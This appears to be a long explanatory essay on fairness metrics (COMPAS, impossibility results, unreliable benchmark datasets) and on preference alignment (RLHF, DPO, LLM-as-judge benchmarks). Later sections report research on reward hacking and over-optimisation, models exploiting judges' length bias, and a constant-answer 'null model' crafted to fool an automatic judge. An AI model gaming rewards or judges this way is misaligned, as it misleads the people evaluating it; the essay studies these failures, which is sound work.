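When y = 0, the two sides are false positive rates, the shares of non-reoffenders whom the tool flags. When y = 1, they are the shares of reoffenders whom it flags. If those shares are equal, so are the false negative rates, the shares of reoffenders whom it does not flag.

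Predictive parity starts from the flag and looks forward to the outcome:

$$P(Y=1 \mid \hat{Y}=1, A=a) = P(Y=1 \mid \hat{Y}=1, A=b)$$

Each side is a positive predictive value, the share of flagged people who do reoffend. Calibration requires this equality at every score, so people who score 7 are equally likely to reoffend whichever group they belong to: P(Y=1 | S=s, A=a) = P(Y=1 | S=s, A=b) for every s. A calibrated score can still fail predictive parity at some cut-off, because very high scores may make up a larger share of one group's scores above it.

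### What ProPublica and Northpointe disagreed about

ProPublica treated any COMPAS score above 4 out of 10 (medium or high) as a prediction that the defendant would reoffend. The table lists its results alongside the three criteria. The 35 per cent figure follows from the other numbers.

| Criterion | Share compared | Black defendants (%) | White defendants (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Medium or high score, among all defendants | 59 | 35 |
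| Equalised odds | Medium or high score, among those who did not reoffend | 45 | 23 |
| Equalised odds | Low score, among those who did reoffend | 28 | 48 |
| Predictive parity | Reoffended, among those with a medium or high score | 63 | 59 |

ProPublica based its charge of bias on the two middle rows. Northpointe, the company that makes COMPAS, answered with the last row, where the groups are nearly equal. Another group of critics, Flores and colleagues, showed that the scores were also well calibrated. Some critics thought a cut-off of 4 was too low and suggested 7, but Chouldechova found a large gap in error rates at 7 as well.

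In its reply to the company, ProPublica wrote that the customers for COMPAS are mainly judges, and that the test looks very different to defendants, especially those it wrongly classifies as future criminals. The two fairness criteria match these two perspectives. A judge who sees a high score wants to know how likely the person is to reoffend, which is the probability used in predictive parity. A defendant who is not going to reoffend wants to know the chance of getting a high score anyway, which is the probability used in equalised odds. Both sides had calculated correctly, and more data from Broward County could not have settled which probability mattered.

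### Why no score can satisfy both

COMPAS could not have passed both tests, and a short calculation explains why. Take a group of N people in which a share p, the base rate, reoffend. The tool misses a share FNR of the reoffenders (the false negative rate), so it correctly flags pN(1 − FNR) people. Let PPV be the positive predictive value. For every correct flag there are then (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones, and multiplying these gives the number of people flagged by mistake. The false positive rate, FPR, is that number divided by the (1 − p)N people who do not reoffend. N cancels, which leaves the identity that Chouldechova published:

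$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p} \cdot \frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}} \cdot (1-\text{FNR})$$

If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different base rates, only the first factor differs, so their false positive rates must differ.

Suppose that in both groups 70% of the people the tool flags reoffend (a PPV of 0.7) and the tool misses 30% of reoffenders (an FNR of 0.3). Each group has 1,000 people. In the first group the base rate is 0.5, and the tool flags 350 of the 500 reoffenders and 150 of the 500 other people, for a false positive rate of 0.30. In the second group the base rate is 0.3, and the tool flags 210 of the 300 reoffenders and 90 of the 700 other people, for a false positive rate of 0.13. Although PPV and FNR are equal across the groups, a person who does not reoffend is more than twice as likely to be flagged in the first group as in the second.

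Each way of closing the gap has a drawback. Keeping PPV at 0.7 and cutting the first group's false positive rate to 0.13 would mean missing 70 per cent of its reoffenders instead of 30. The court could also use a different cut-off for each group, but then a flag would no longer mean the same thing for everyone.

Chouldechova gives base rates of reoffending in the Broward County data of 51 per cent for black defendants and 39 per cent for white defendants. If the positive predictive value and false negative rate had been equal across the two groups, this difference alone would have made the false positive rate for black defendants about 1.6 times the rate for white defendants. The actual ratio was about 1.9. Most of the remaining gap arises because COMPAS missed a smaller share of black reoffenders than of white ones.

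Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a more general result that does not depend on a cut-off. They considered three conditions: calibration within each group, the same average score in both groups for people who reoffend, and the same average score in both groups for people who do not. A score can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or the base rates are equal. A score that approximately meets all three must approximately fit one of those two cases.

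The proofs take the base rate as given, which is reasonable in mathematics but questionable in court. The data record new arrests or charges, so they miss crimes that lead to neither. If the police watch one neighbourhood more closely, its residents will appear to reoffend more often. Equalised odds, predictive parity and calibration all use the recorded outcome, so any such error affects them. Demographic parity doesn't use it, which is one argument for that criterion, though it is otherwise poorly suited to court decisions.

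### Adult, COMPAS and German Credit

Researchers still turned fairness into a benchmark problem. They could choose one criterion, propose a way to train a classifier that came closer to meeting it, and report how much accuracy the classifier lost. They needed only a table of data about people, with an outcome to predict and a column for race or sex.

*Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (Fabris, Messina and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 558 articles on fairness published at major conferences and workshops between 2014 and June 2021. The articles used 226 datasets, more than 100 of them only once. The most used were Adult (118 uses), COMPAS (81) and German Credit (35). Fabris and colleagues doubt that any of the three is suitable as a general benchmark, because of contrived prediction tasks, noisy data, serious coding mistakes and the datasets' age. Many papers on German Credit, for example, test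 for discrimination by sex, although nobody can reliably work out a borrower's sex from the dataset.

The Adult dataset comes from a 1994 US census survey. The task, which has no practical use, is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021) report in *Retiring Adult* that an early fairness paper chose the dataset in 2009 partly because it included sensitive attributes such as race and sex, and that more than 300 fairness papers had used it by 2021. They traced the data back to the original census records and recovered people's exact incomes so that they could change the $50,000 threshold.

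Results on the Adult census data depend heavily on its income threshold of $50,000, which was a high income in 1994. About a quarter of the people in the data earned more than that, but only about 12 per cent of black people and 11 per cent of women did. A model can therefore score well on these groups by predicting a low income for nearly everyone. A simple classifier was right for 85 per cent of all people, but for 91.4 per cent of black people and 92.7 per cent of women, whereas models often do worse on historically disadvantaged groups. When Ding and colleagues moved the threshold to around $25,000, close to the median income, three standard methods for achieving demographic parity reduced accuracy much more than they had at $50,000. A paper that reported achieving parity on Adult with little loss of accuracy may therefore owe that result to the choice of threshold.

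They built five prediction tasks from newer census data as replacements, with up to 3.2 million people each. The effect of the same fairness method varied widely from state to state. Training a model in one state and using it in another could improve or worsen both accuracy and fairness, with no clear pattern. Researchers adopted the new data quickly, but a result on one population was still weak evidence about another.

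COMPAS has a different problem. Its data describe a real decision about real people, but Bao and colleagues argue, in a paper that *Beyond Incompatibility* (2022) summarises, that researchers used them as though the details of criminal justice did not matter. They say that the recorded outcome is a poor measure of what it stands for, that no reliable ground truth exists to correct it, and that race affects both the other columns and how people entered the sample. A better score on such data may look like a contribution to criminal justice when it is not one. *Beyond Incompatibility* accepts these concerns but still reports results on COMPAS because its method improves on an earlier one that was tested there, reasoning that can keep a benchmark in use long after researchers stop trusting it.

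The dataset also contained a mistake. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that ProPublica had applied its two-year cut-off to people who did not reoffend but forgotten to apply it to those who did, and so kept too many reoffenders. A simple correction lowers the recidivism rate in the data from 45.1 to 36.2 per cent. The base rates and predictive values given above are therefore too high. The error rates hardly change, so ProPublica's main finding still holds. In the three years before the mistake was reported, a growing number of researchers had built on these files, apparently without checking them closely.

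### Unstable rankings

More recently, *Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research* (Simson, Fabris and Kern, 2024) examined how researchers handled data in 280 experiments from 142 papers. For half of the prediction experiments, readers could not tell for certain which columns the model had used. Of 59 papers that explained how they handled race in COMPAS, 38 dropped some racial groups, 20 merged groups, and one used the full data. None of the usual treatments kept Asian or Native American defendants as separate groups. Having exactly two groups makes comparison convenient, but it is odd for research on discrimination to drop minorities for that reason.

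They then took nine papers that used the same Portuguese bank's marketing data and found seven different ways of preparing it. They trained 13 ordinary models on each version and ranked them by predictive performance and by equalised odds. The performance rankings were similar across versions, with an average correlation of 0.75, where 1 would mean an identical order. The equalised odds rankings had an average correlation of 0.04, which is close to no relation, and the second-fairest model on one version was the second-least fair on another.

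In *Bias Begins with Data*, Simson, Fabris and colleagues (2025) compared an ordinary classifier with seven methods designed to make models fairer. They trained 5,440 models on 44 datasets, using various sensitive attributes. No method was consistently best. In many cases, the method changed the fairness score by no more than 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the change was larger, accuracy often fell.

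Part of the instability is due to chance. Most papers report a single model, chosen from a handful of training runs, and *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) found that individual models trained on the same data can have radically different error rates for each group. When the study combined many models, the gap in false positive rates on COMPAS shrank to between 1.8 and 3 per cent, and much of the unfairness that other papers had reported was hard to reproduce. These results suggest that some papers corrected a bias that a second training run would have removed. However, the study trained new models on the court data and did not test the scores that judges saw, so it is not evidence that Northpointe's scores were fair. The identity also still applies, so when base rates are unequal, a model with nearly equal false positive rates must have unequal predictive values or miss different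 shares of reoffenders in each group.

On these findings, the scores in fairness papers are weaker evidence than the robustness scores on CIFAR-10, which at least rank most models in a stable order. Each RobustBench ranking uses one standard test on one dataset, prepared in one way, whereas fairness researchers used the same datasets without a common procedure for preparing them and testing models on them.

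### Five traps

A deeper criticism is that these papers measure the wrong object, a problem that better data would not fix. Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, argue that fairness and justice are properties of social and legal systems such as employment and criminal justice, not of a technical tool on its own. They call treating the tool by itself as fair or unfair an "abstraction error" and describe five traps that follow from it. Their team included computer scientists who had worked on fairness criteria.

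In the framing trap, researchers model only part of the system that produces the outcome. A risk tool may be guaranteed to keep racial disparity below some level, but judges make the decisions, and they follow such tools inconsistently. If they depart from the recommendations more often for one group, the guarantee does not extend to their decisions. The portability trap comes from programmers' preference for reusable code. The same "fair classification" method can be applied to job applications and bail hearings, although a wrongly rejected applicant and a wrongly jailed defendant suffer different harms.

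The formalism trap is the mistake of supposing that a formula can capture the whole meaning of fairness. For example, computer scientists have turned the 80 per cent rule, a rule of thumb in US employment guidelines, into a measure of bias. In law, applying the rule is only the first step. The employer may then show that its hiring test is related to the job, and the applicant may show that a less discriminatory alternative existed. Legality also depends on the reason for a decision. Firing someone because of race is illegal, but firing the same person for another reason can be legal, and no criterion based on outcomes can distinguish the two cases.

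The ripple effect trap is forgetting that a new tool changes the people around it. Judges may defer to a score because it looks rigorous, or resist it because they resent a private company's influence. They may come to care more about preventing future crime than about rehabilitation, because only the risk of future crime is scored. Finally, researchers fall into the solutionism trap when they never consider that the best answer may be not to build a tool.

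Selbst and colleagues support this mainly by argument, with few measurements. Later evidence supports at least the first and fourth traps. When Kentucky introduced risk assessments, white defendants benefited more than black defendants, according to research quoted in Narayanan's *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (2025). This happened because judges became more lenient in setting bail, and did so more in mostly white rural counties than in racially mixed urban areas, not because the score was more biased. Even a perfect fairness score for the tool would not have shown this difference.

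### Narayanan's objection

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, co-wrote a standard textbook on fairness and machine learning and calls the work "a half-decade-long exercise in disillusionment". His essay goes further than the five traps. He argues that even if ProPublica had found no racial disparity in COMPAS, it would still be unclear whether a state may lock people up for crimes they have not yet committed, or use a score that defendants can hardly understand or challenge. These objections have a long history in legal philosophy, but the fairness criteria address none of them because they only compare defendants with one another.

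He thinks the narrow question won partly because it suited everybody. Computer scientists got a tractable problem, legal scholars got new puzzles under familiar laws, and journalists got a story that readers grasped at once. Companies could accept it because a technical adjustment is less threatening than a demand to change how they hire. This explains absorption more fully than a taste for benchmarks alone, and it fits the fact that the adversarial examples boom, which had no such coalition behind it, stayed mostly inside computer science. But it is one participant's reading of the history, and it is hard to test.

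Narayanan concludes that the movement has been only minimally effective at preventing harm from automated decisions. He does list successes, which he credits to public scrutiny and legal pressure. Amazon scrapped a CV-screening program that was biased against women, Facebook changed how it targets advertisements, and UK police altered a risk tool over concerns that it flagged too many people from poorer neighbourhoods. In most other cases, he argues, the harm came from a broken institution, the lack of any way to appeal, or a political disagreement about how far to redress past injustice.

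He does admire some quantitative work, including a study that asked people to choose between being the victim of certain crimes and spending various lengths of time in jail. The answers implied that detention could be justified only for people with an extremely high risk of committing serious crime, and that no existing tool can identify those people. This result applies to the whole practice of detention and doesn't require comparing groups.

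### What the formulas are good for

Defenders of formal criteria can reply that the trade-offs remain when people make the decisions instead of an algorithm. Kleinberg and colleagues note that their theorem applies equally to scores that people assign. A judge who relies on intuition will also have unequal error rates or unequal predictive values if base rates differ, but nobody will be able to say which, or by how much. Before 2016, a court official could ask for a tool that was fair in every sense without knowing that this was impossible. The theorem makes the need to choose explicit, though Kleinberg and colleagues decline to recommend how to choose. Mathematics alone cannot settle the choice because fairness, as Chouldechova writes, is "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one".

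Formulas also make audits possible. ProPublica could make a specific accusation against COMPAS because a false positive rate is precisely defined, and Northpointe could reply in the same terms. Narayanan himself observes that bias is easier to quantify in a centralised automated system than in thousands of scattered human decisions. He and his textbook's co-authors defend equal error rates as a meaningful measure, but hold that fairness metrics are at best diagnostics and nobody should treat them as constraints. Selbst and colleagues do not reject mathematics either, and suggest that different definitions may address the concerns of different groups.

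The two sides are therefore closer than their titles suggest, since both treat a large gap in error rates as a reason to investigate. They disagree about what should happen next, and here the critics have the better case against the benchmark papers, which mostly train a model to close the gap without investigating it. Weerts and colleagues connect this to Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In one of their examples, a bank uses a model to decide who gets a loan, which helps applicants who can repay it but harms those who cannot. The bank could reach demographic parity by lending to more people in the poorer group who will default, which would hurt the people the criterion was meant to protect.

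### A conference of its own

Unlike research on adversarial examples, fairness research acquired its own major conference, where its critics also published. The ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT) grew out of a workshop first held in 2014 and published the paper on the five traps in 2019. *Four Years of FAccT* (Laufer, Jain and colleagues, 2022) analysed the 224 papers and abstracts the conference published from 2018 to 2021. Fairness was a topic in 69 per cent of them, and machine learning dominated throughout. But the share of work on law, social science and ethics rose, and accountability became more prominent every year. About 30 per cent of the papers belonged to the humanities, social sciences or arts, and a third used qualitative methods such as interviews.

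Only 75 of the papers, about a third, used an off-the-shelf dataset, and Adult, COMPAS and German Credit were again the most common. Benchmark work mostly appeared elsewhere. *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers* (Hort, Chen and colleagues, 2022) covers 341 papers on methods for reducing bias. Of these, 38 appeared at NeurIPS and 27 at ICML, the two general machine learning conferences with the most papers in the survey, compared with 13 at FAccT. So the broadening of FAccT does not mean that the field as a whole gave up benchmark scores.

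Audits of deployed systems developed alongside the benchmarks. Much of the FAccT work on accountability proposed auditing tools or industry standards, although Laufer and colleagues found little on regulation or enforcing compliance. In hiring, bias audits have become standard practice, and vendors advertise that their software has passed them. Unlike experiments on the Adult dataset, these audits at least examine products that affect people. Laufer and colleagues also surveyed people involved in FAccT, who generally thought the conference had affected deployed systems less than they expected. Only 60 of the 918 people contacted replied, so the survey is weak evidence of the community's opinion.

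### The growth of the literature

Hort and colleagues counted fewer than ten papers on reducing bias per year from 2009 to 2016, then 20 in 2017 and 46 in 2018. This timing fits a boom that started after the COMPAS article, allowing a year or two for research and publication.

For later years, *Whose fairness?* (Shrestha, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) assembles a sample of 692 papers on bias in AI, found by searching databases, following citations and screening the results by hand. It includes 53 papers from 2021, 145 from 2023, 154 from 2024 and 156 from 2025. The sample is far from complete, since Fabris and colleagues had already found 558 articles by the middle of 2021. It can therefore show the direction of growth but not the size of the field. The counts suggest a second rise after 2021, which coincided with the spread of large language models, and a plateau since 2023. More than a fifth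 of the sample is about language models and text.

In the same sample, 58 per cent of the papers on general fairness methods had a first author in the United States. Other parts of the field borrow criteria and datasets from this work, so where it is done affects what gets measured. Simson and colleagues compared 36 fairness datasets with anti-discrimination laws and human rights charters from several continents. All these laws and charters protect religion, but none of the datasets records it. Three datasets include information on disability, which no experiment in their survey used.

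### Many objectives and cheap scores

Each fairness criterion is as precise as the min–max formula for adversarial examples, but there are dozens of them, so the field has no fixed objective. This kept the argument over values visible, because authors had to pick a criterion and readers could ask why. The drawback is that an author whose method does badly on equalised odds can report demographic parity instead.

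Fairness research had shared datasets from the beginning, including Adult and COMPAS, which are both free to download. Rankings were unstable because the field lacked a common score, and it never had a leaderboard with the authority of RobustBench.

Fairness methods are easy to evaluate. The most popular datasets are small tables that a laptop can process in minutes, and free software packages include them along with the standard methods and metrics. Researchers don't have to collect human judgments or devise an attacker. Studying a system in use takes far more work, because somebody has to follow what judges or managers do with the scores. A student who needs a publication within a year therefore has an obvious reason to use the standard datasets instead.

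Finally, a fairness score can improve while people are treated no better. Vendors of hiring software let auditors check their products for bias, but as far as Narayanan knows, none has allowed an independent audit of whether the products predict job performance. When journalists tested one tool that assesses applicants by video, its ratings rose considerably after they digitally added a bookshelf to the background. Narayanan calls such tools elaborate random number generators. A real random number generator would satisfy demographic parity and equalised odds exactly, because it would select the same share of every group regardless of ability.

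## Preference alignment and the win rate

Unlike fairness researchers, who never agreed on one score, preference alignment researchers settled early on one kind of evidence, a judge's choice between two answers. They train a language model on such choices and then usually test it by having a judge compare its answers with another model's. The standard score is the win rate, the share of comparisons in which the judge prefers the tested model's answer. In much of the academic work, the judge is itself a language model.

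### Fitting a reward to comparisons

In RLHF, the method behind InstructGPT and ChatGPT, people choose the better of two answers to a prompt x. Developers then fit a reward model, which gives each answer a number r, with a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

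The left side is the probability that a person prefers answer y₁ to answer y₂. If the two rewards are equal, each answer wins half the time. A gap of 1 gives the answer with the higher reward a 73 per cent chance of winning, and a gap of 2 gives it 88 per cent. Only the gap matters, so a reward of 7 has no meaning by itself. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people made as probable as possible.

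*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026), a synthesis of more than fifty papers, explains how real preferences break the formula's assumptions. Someone may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A because a different quality decides each comparison, and no set of rewards can reproduce that cycle. People also differ from one another. If raters choose A over B 60 per cent of the time, comparisons of two answers cannot show whether they are split into two firm camps or all lean slightly towards A.

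In the last stage, developers train the language model, written π, to earn a high reward without moving too far from the model it started as, π_ref:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

The KL divergence measures the distance between the two models. It is the average, over answers the new model writes, of the logarithm of the factor by which each answer's probability has changed. The number β sets how heavily training penalizes this distance. Without the penalty, training could push the model towards odd text that the reward model overrates.

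This problem has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

The best model multiplies each answer's original probability by a factor that grows with the reward, then divides by Z(x) so that the probabilities add up to one. A small β can turn a modest majority into near-unanimity. Suppose the starting model gave only A and B, equally often, and the raters chose A 60 per cent of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of 0.41. With β = 1, the trained model gives A 60 per cent of the time. With β = 0.1, it gives A about 98 per cent of the time, and B almost disappears even though the raters chose it 40 per cent of the time. Raheja and Pochhi use the term "preference collapse" for the extreme case, in which there is no penalty and only one answer remains.

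### Removing the reward model

Reinforcement learning is an awkward way to reach this solution. The language model has to write answers throughout training, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusts the language model's weights. *A Comprehensive Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) notes that this requires four models in memory: the one in training, its starting version, the reward model and a critic, which predicts how much reward to expect. The results also depend on settings that are hard to get right.

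Rafailov and colleagues found a way around most of this in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), the paper that introduced DPO. They rearranged the exact solution to give the reward in terms of the two language models:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Nobody can compute Z(x), because it is a sum over every possible answer. But the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the gap between two rewards for the same prompt, and Z(x) is the same in both, so it cancels. Developers can therefore skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the recorded choices, by minimising

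$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

where y_w is the answer the judge preferred, y_l is the one the judge rejected, and π_θ is the model in training.

Before training starts, the two models are identical, so both log-ratios are 0 and the loss is 0.69. Suppose β = 0.1 and, after some training, the log-ratio is +2 for the preferred answer and −3 for the rejected one. The preferred answer is now about seven times as probable as it was, and the rejected one about a twentieth as probable. The margin inside σ is 0.1 × (2 − (−3)) = 0.5. The model's implied probability that the judge prefers y_w is σ(0.5), or 62 per cent, and the loss is −log 0.62, or about 0.47.

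The formula is also easy to modify, which helped produce many papers. DPO's loss is −log σ(z), where z is the margin, and it keeps falling as z grows. Identity preference optimisation (IPO) instead uses (z − 1)², which penalises a margin above 1 and so discourages the model from becoming too certain. Another variant, SimPO, drops the starting model and divides each log-probability by the length of the answer. The bibliography of *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) lists self-play, multi-objective, hybrid, stepwise and "controllable" versions, several of them published at leading conferences.

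### From intentions to preferred answers

The worry behind this research was that an AI system might not pursue what its operators intend. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) proposed building agents that behave as their users want by learning a reward from people's feedback. They expected the hard part to come later, with tasks whose results people cannot evaluate unaided. For those tasks, they suggested training other AI systems to help people evaluate the results.

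Researchers gradually changed what they measured. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues trained game-playing programs on human choices without showing them the games' scores, so the researchers could use those scores to check whether learning from preferences led to success in the games. Helpful answers have no such score, so Ouyang and colleagues mainly reported how often contractors preferred InstructGPT's output. The DPO paper used GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, to judge summaries and dialogue, and included a smaller study to check that people agreed. After that, many papers reported only automatic judgments.

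Each step had a sensible reason, usually cost. Together they replaced "will an AI pursue what its operators intend?" with "which answer does a judge prefer?" The second question is about one piece of text at a time. The judge cannot see why the model wrote it or what the model would do in another situation, and can reward accuracy only when able to check it. A simple preference is least informative for tasks that people cannot evaluate unaided, which were central to the 2018 proposal.

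### Four scoring devices

Four benchmarks did most to turn preferences into rankings.

| Benchmark | Material | Judge | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 80 two-turn conversations | GPT-4 | Mark out of 10, or a choice between two answers |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 805 instructions | GPT-4 Turbo | Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo's own answers |
| Chatbot Arena | Whatever visitors type | The visitors | Rating based on the Bradley–Terry formula |
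| RewardBench | 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer | Labels fixed in advance | Share of pairs that a reward model ranks correctly |

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) introduced the first automatic test in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with human experts on 85 per cent of comparisons, while the experts agreed with one another on 81 per cent. This result was the main argument for replacing people with a model. It is a good argument for typical comparisons, but a model that agrees with experts on average can still make consistent mistakes, and a training method can learn to exploit them.

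The same paper documented several such mistakes. When GPT-4 was shown two similar answers in both orders, it reached the same verdict only 65 per cent of the time. Claude-v1, an early model from Anthropic, did so 24 per cent of the time and mostly favoured whichever answer came first. The researchers also lengthened answers that contained a list by adding a reworded copy of the list. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 preferred the padded version in 91 per cent of cases, and GPT-4 in 9 per cent. GPT-4 also appeared to favour its own answers, by about 10 per cent, but the data were too limited to be sure.

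GPT-4 resisted that crude trick, but it still favoured ordinary answers when they were longer. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) asked the benchmark's baseline model for concise and verbose answers and compared both with its normal ones. Each set should have won about half the time, but the concise answers won 22.9 per cent of comparisons and the verbose answers 64.3 per cent. They then fitted a statistical model of the judge's choices to estimate the win rate if both answers were equally long. This narrowed the range to between 41.9 and 51.6 per cent, and the corrected ranking agreed better with Chatbot Arena's.

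The correction dealt with length but left other weaknesses. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) built a "null model" that gave the same answer to every instruction. They designed the answer to confuse the judge, and the model achieved a length-controlled win rate of 86.5 per cent. No honest research group would submit such a model, but the experiment shows that a high score does not guarantee good answers.

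Chatbot Arena uses human voters instead of automatic judges. A visitor types any question, reads two answers without knowing which models wrote them, and votes. The site converts the votes into ratings, and a lead of 100 points corresponds to winning about 64 per cent of the time. People have biases too, and companies found ways to exploit the ranking. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta had privately tested 27 versions of its models on the site before releasing Llama 4. When scores depend partly on luck, a company that tests many versions and publishes only the best one will look better than it is.

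RewardBench, which Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues released in 2024, tests the reward models used in training. In its safety category, the better answer is often a refusal, but some questions only sound dangerous, and refusing those is wrong. This category is closer to the original safety concern than a general win rate is. The benchmark became too easy within about a year. The same kinds of model scored about 20 percentage points lower on average on its successor, *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025).

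### What happens when training pushes on the proxy

A reward model is a proxy for human judgement, and the more strongly developers optimise against it, the more its errors matter. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a large reward model in place of human judges, who would have been too expensive to consult at every stage of training. They trained smaller reward models on the large model's labels, optimised answers against the smaller models, and scored those answers with the large one. As optimisation continued, the smaller models' scores kept rising, while the large model's scores rose at first and then fell.

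They also tried a simpler kind of optimisation, which draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the large model's score followed

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\,d)$$

where a and b depend on the reward model. The curve peaks at d = a/2b, and any further optimisation makes the answers worse. Larger reward models and more comparison data reduced the damage. The experiment assumes that a large reward model goes wrong in roughly the way people's judgement would, which is uncertain, but later syntheses accept the pattern. *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) lists over-optimisation among the documented failures of RLHF, along with reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward without doing what the reward was for.

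DPO is also prone to over-optimisation, even though it has no separate reward model. The original paper left open how the problem would appear in DPO and suggested that a slight decline in one of its own experiments might be an example. In a 2024 follow-up, Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO and similar methods deteriorated in much the same way, often before completing one pass through the training data.

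A preference for long answers is the easiest error to exploit. Xiao and colleagues report that models trained with either RLHF or DPO learn to exploit shortcuts such as length and style. In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Singhal, Goyal and colleagues replaced the reward model with a reward for length alone, which reproduced most of RLHF's improvement over a model that had only learned from examples. Some of that improvement may be real, since a longer answer can contain more useful detail. But a method that makes answers longer will also score well with a judge who likes long answers, so the test cannot reveal an error it shares with the training.

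DPO can also make the preferred answer less probable, because the loss depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios. In the example above they were +2 and −3. Values of −1 and −6 give the same margin of 0.5 and the same loss of 0.47, but they make the preferred answer only about a third as probable as it was at the start. The lost probability can go to answers that no judge ever saw.

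Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) studied this effect, which they call likelihood displacement, in *Unintentional Unalignment*. Training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" can sharply raise the probability of "Yes". They also tried to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse unsafe requests. In many of the training pairs, both the preferred and the rejected answers were refusals. The share of unsafe requests that the model refused fell from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent. They traced the effect to pairs of answers that the model represents in similar ways. Removing those pairs from the data helped prevent the failure, which the training loss does not reveal.

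Raheja and Pochhi connect displacement to offline data, meaning comparisons collected before training begins. With PPO, the model writes new answers during training and the reward model scores them, so a bad answer that becomes more probable can receive a low score. DPO doesn't generate or score new answers during training. Some newer methods collect fresh comparisons between rounds of DPO, which makes them less simple than standard DPO.

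### Why it suited universities

In *Lecture 6*, on DPO, Lambert recalls that when the method appeared in May 2023, many groups outside the large companies were struggling to reproduce RLHF. Most open models that their makers called aligned had been trained only on example answers. Researchers took until about the autumn to find data and settings that made DPO work. Models such as Zephyr and Tülu 2 then "opened the floodgates" of research on post-training.

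DPO was attractive partly because it needs less memory than PPO. A model with 7 billion parameters takes up about 14 gigabytes at the usual precision, and training it takes much more. PPO may require four models of that size. DPO needs two, and researchers can remove one of them, the starting model, from memory if they compute its probabilities in advance. *Aligning to What?* (2025) gives the lower memory requirement as the reason researchers increasingly favour DPO over PPO. DPO also works like ordinary supervised training, with a fixed dataset and a loss that a student can implement in a few lines.

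But DPO needs the model's weights and the exact probability of each answer, which companies do not provide for their leading chatbots. Open models from Meta, Mistral and others made the research possible. *Analyzing 16,193 LLM Papers for Fun and Profits* (Xia, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) found that universities overtook technology companies as the most prolific publishers of language model papers between 2019 and 2024, and suggests that open models were one of the reasons.

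The automatic judge removed the remaining obstacle, the need for paid human raters. An AlpacaEval run cost less than $10 and took a few minutes. In *Zephyr*, a small team (Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues, 2023) trained a chat model without any human raters of its own. They started from an open model with 7 billion parameters and trained it with DPO on a public dataset in which GPT-4 had rated other models' answers. Training took a few hours. Zephyr scored 7.34 on MT-Bench, ahead of Meta's Llama 2 chat model, which was ten times its size and scored 6.86. GPT-4 both supplied the preferences and graded the test, so part of the gain may reflect GPT-4's particular biases.

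### Counting the papers

Any count of alignment or safety papers, or estimate of alignment training's share of safety papers, would depend on how researchers label their work. *Topics, Authors, and Institutions in Large Language Model Research* (Movva, Balachandar and colleagues, 2023) instead used the similarity of abstracts to sort 16,979 papers on language models, dated January 2018 to early September 2023, into 40 topics. The topic named "Human Feedback & Interaction" has 247 papers. Its share of the language model papers rose from 0.7 per cent before 2023 to 2.8 per cent in 2023, the third-fastest growth of the 40 topics. These shares imply that roughly 180 of the 247 papers appeared in the first eight months of 2023.

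This is the nearest thing to a neutral count, but it includes some research on how people interact with language models that has nothing to do with preference training. It also misses most of the boom, because it stops little more than three months after DPO appeared. Xia and colleagues counted 2,027 papers on language models at 77 computer science conferences in 2022 and 7,109 in 2024. Even if preference papers had kept a constant share of language model papers, their number would have more than tripled.

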